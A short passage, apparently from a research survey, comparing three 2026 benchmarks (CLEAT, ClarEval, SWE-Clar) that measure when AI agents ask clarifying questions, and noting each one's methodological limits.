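Recent benchmarks test whether agents ask at the right times. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to weigh the value of a clarifying question. Given both vague and complete instructions, its agent asked about 85.6% of the vague ones and correctly judged whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. The second figure matters because an agent that always asked would score 100% on the first. Other methods with similar asking rates differed considerably in how well they judged when to ask. The results cover interactive agents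 in general, so they may not carry over to programming.

Two benchmarks focus on coding agents. *ClarEval* (2026) makes clear programming tasks ambiguous, for example by deleting part of the required logic or making the wording imprecise. Its prompt tells the agent to ask when a request is unclear, so the results show how well agents ask when told to, and are weaker evidence of whether they would ask unprompted.

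In *SWE-Clar* (2026), an agent interviews a simulated client whose full requirements it can't see, decides when it has asked enough, and then builds the software. Acceptance tests determine the score for the finished program. The standard version doesn't limit the number of questions, so an agent can ask far more than a real client would tolerate without lowering that score.
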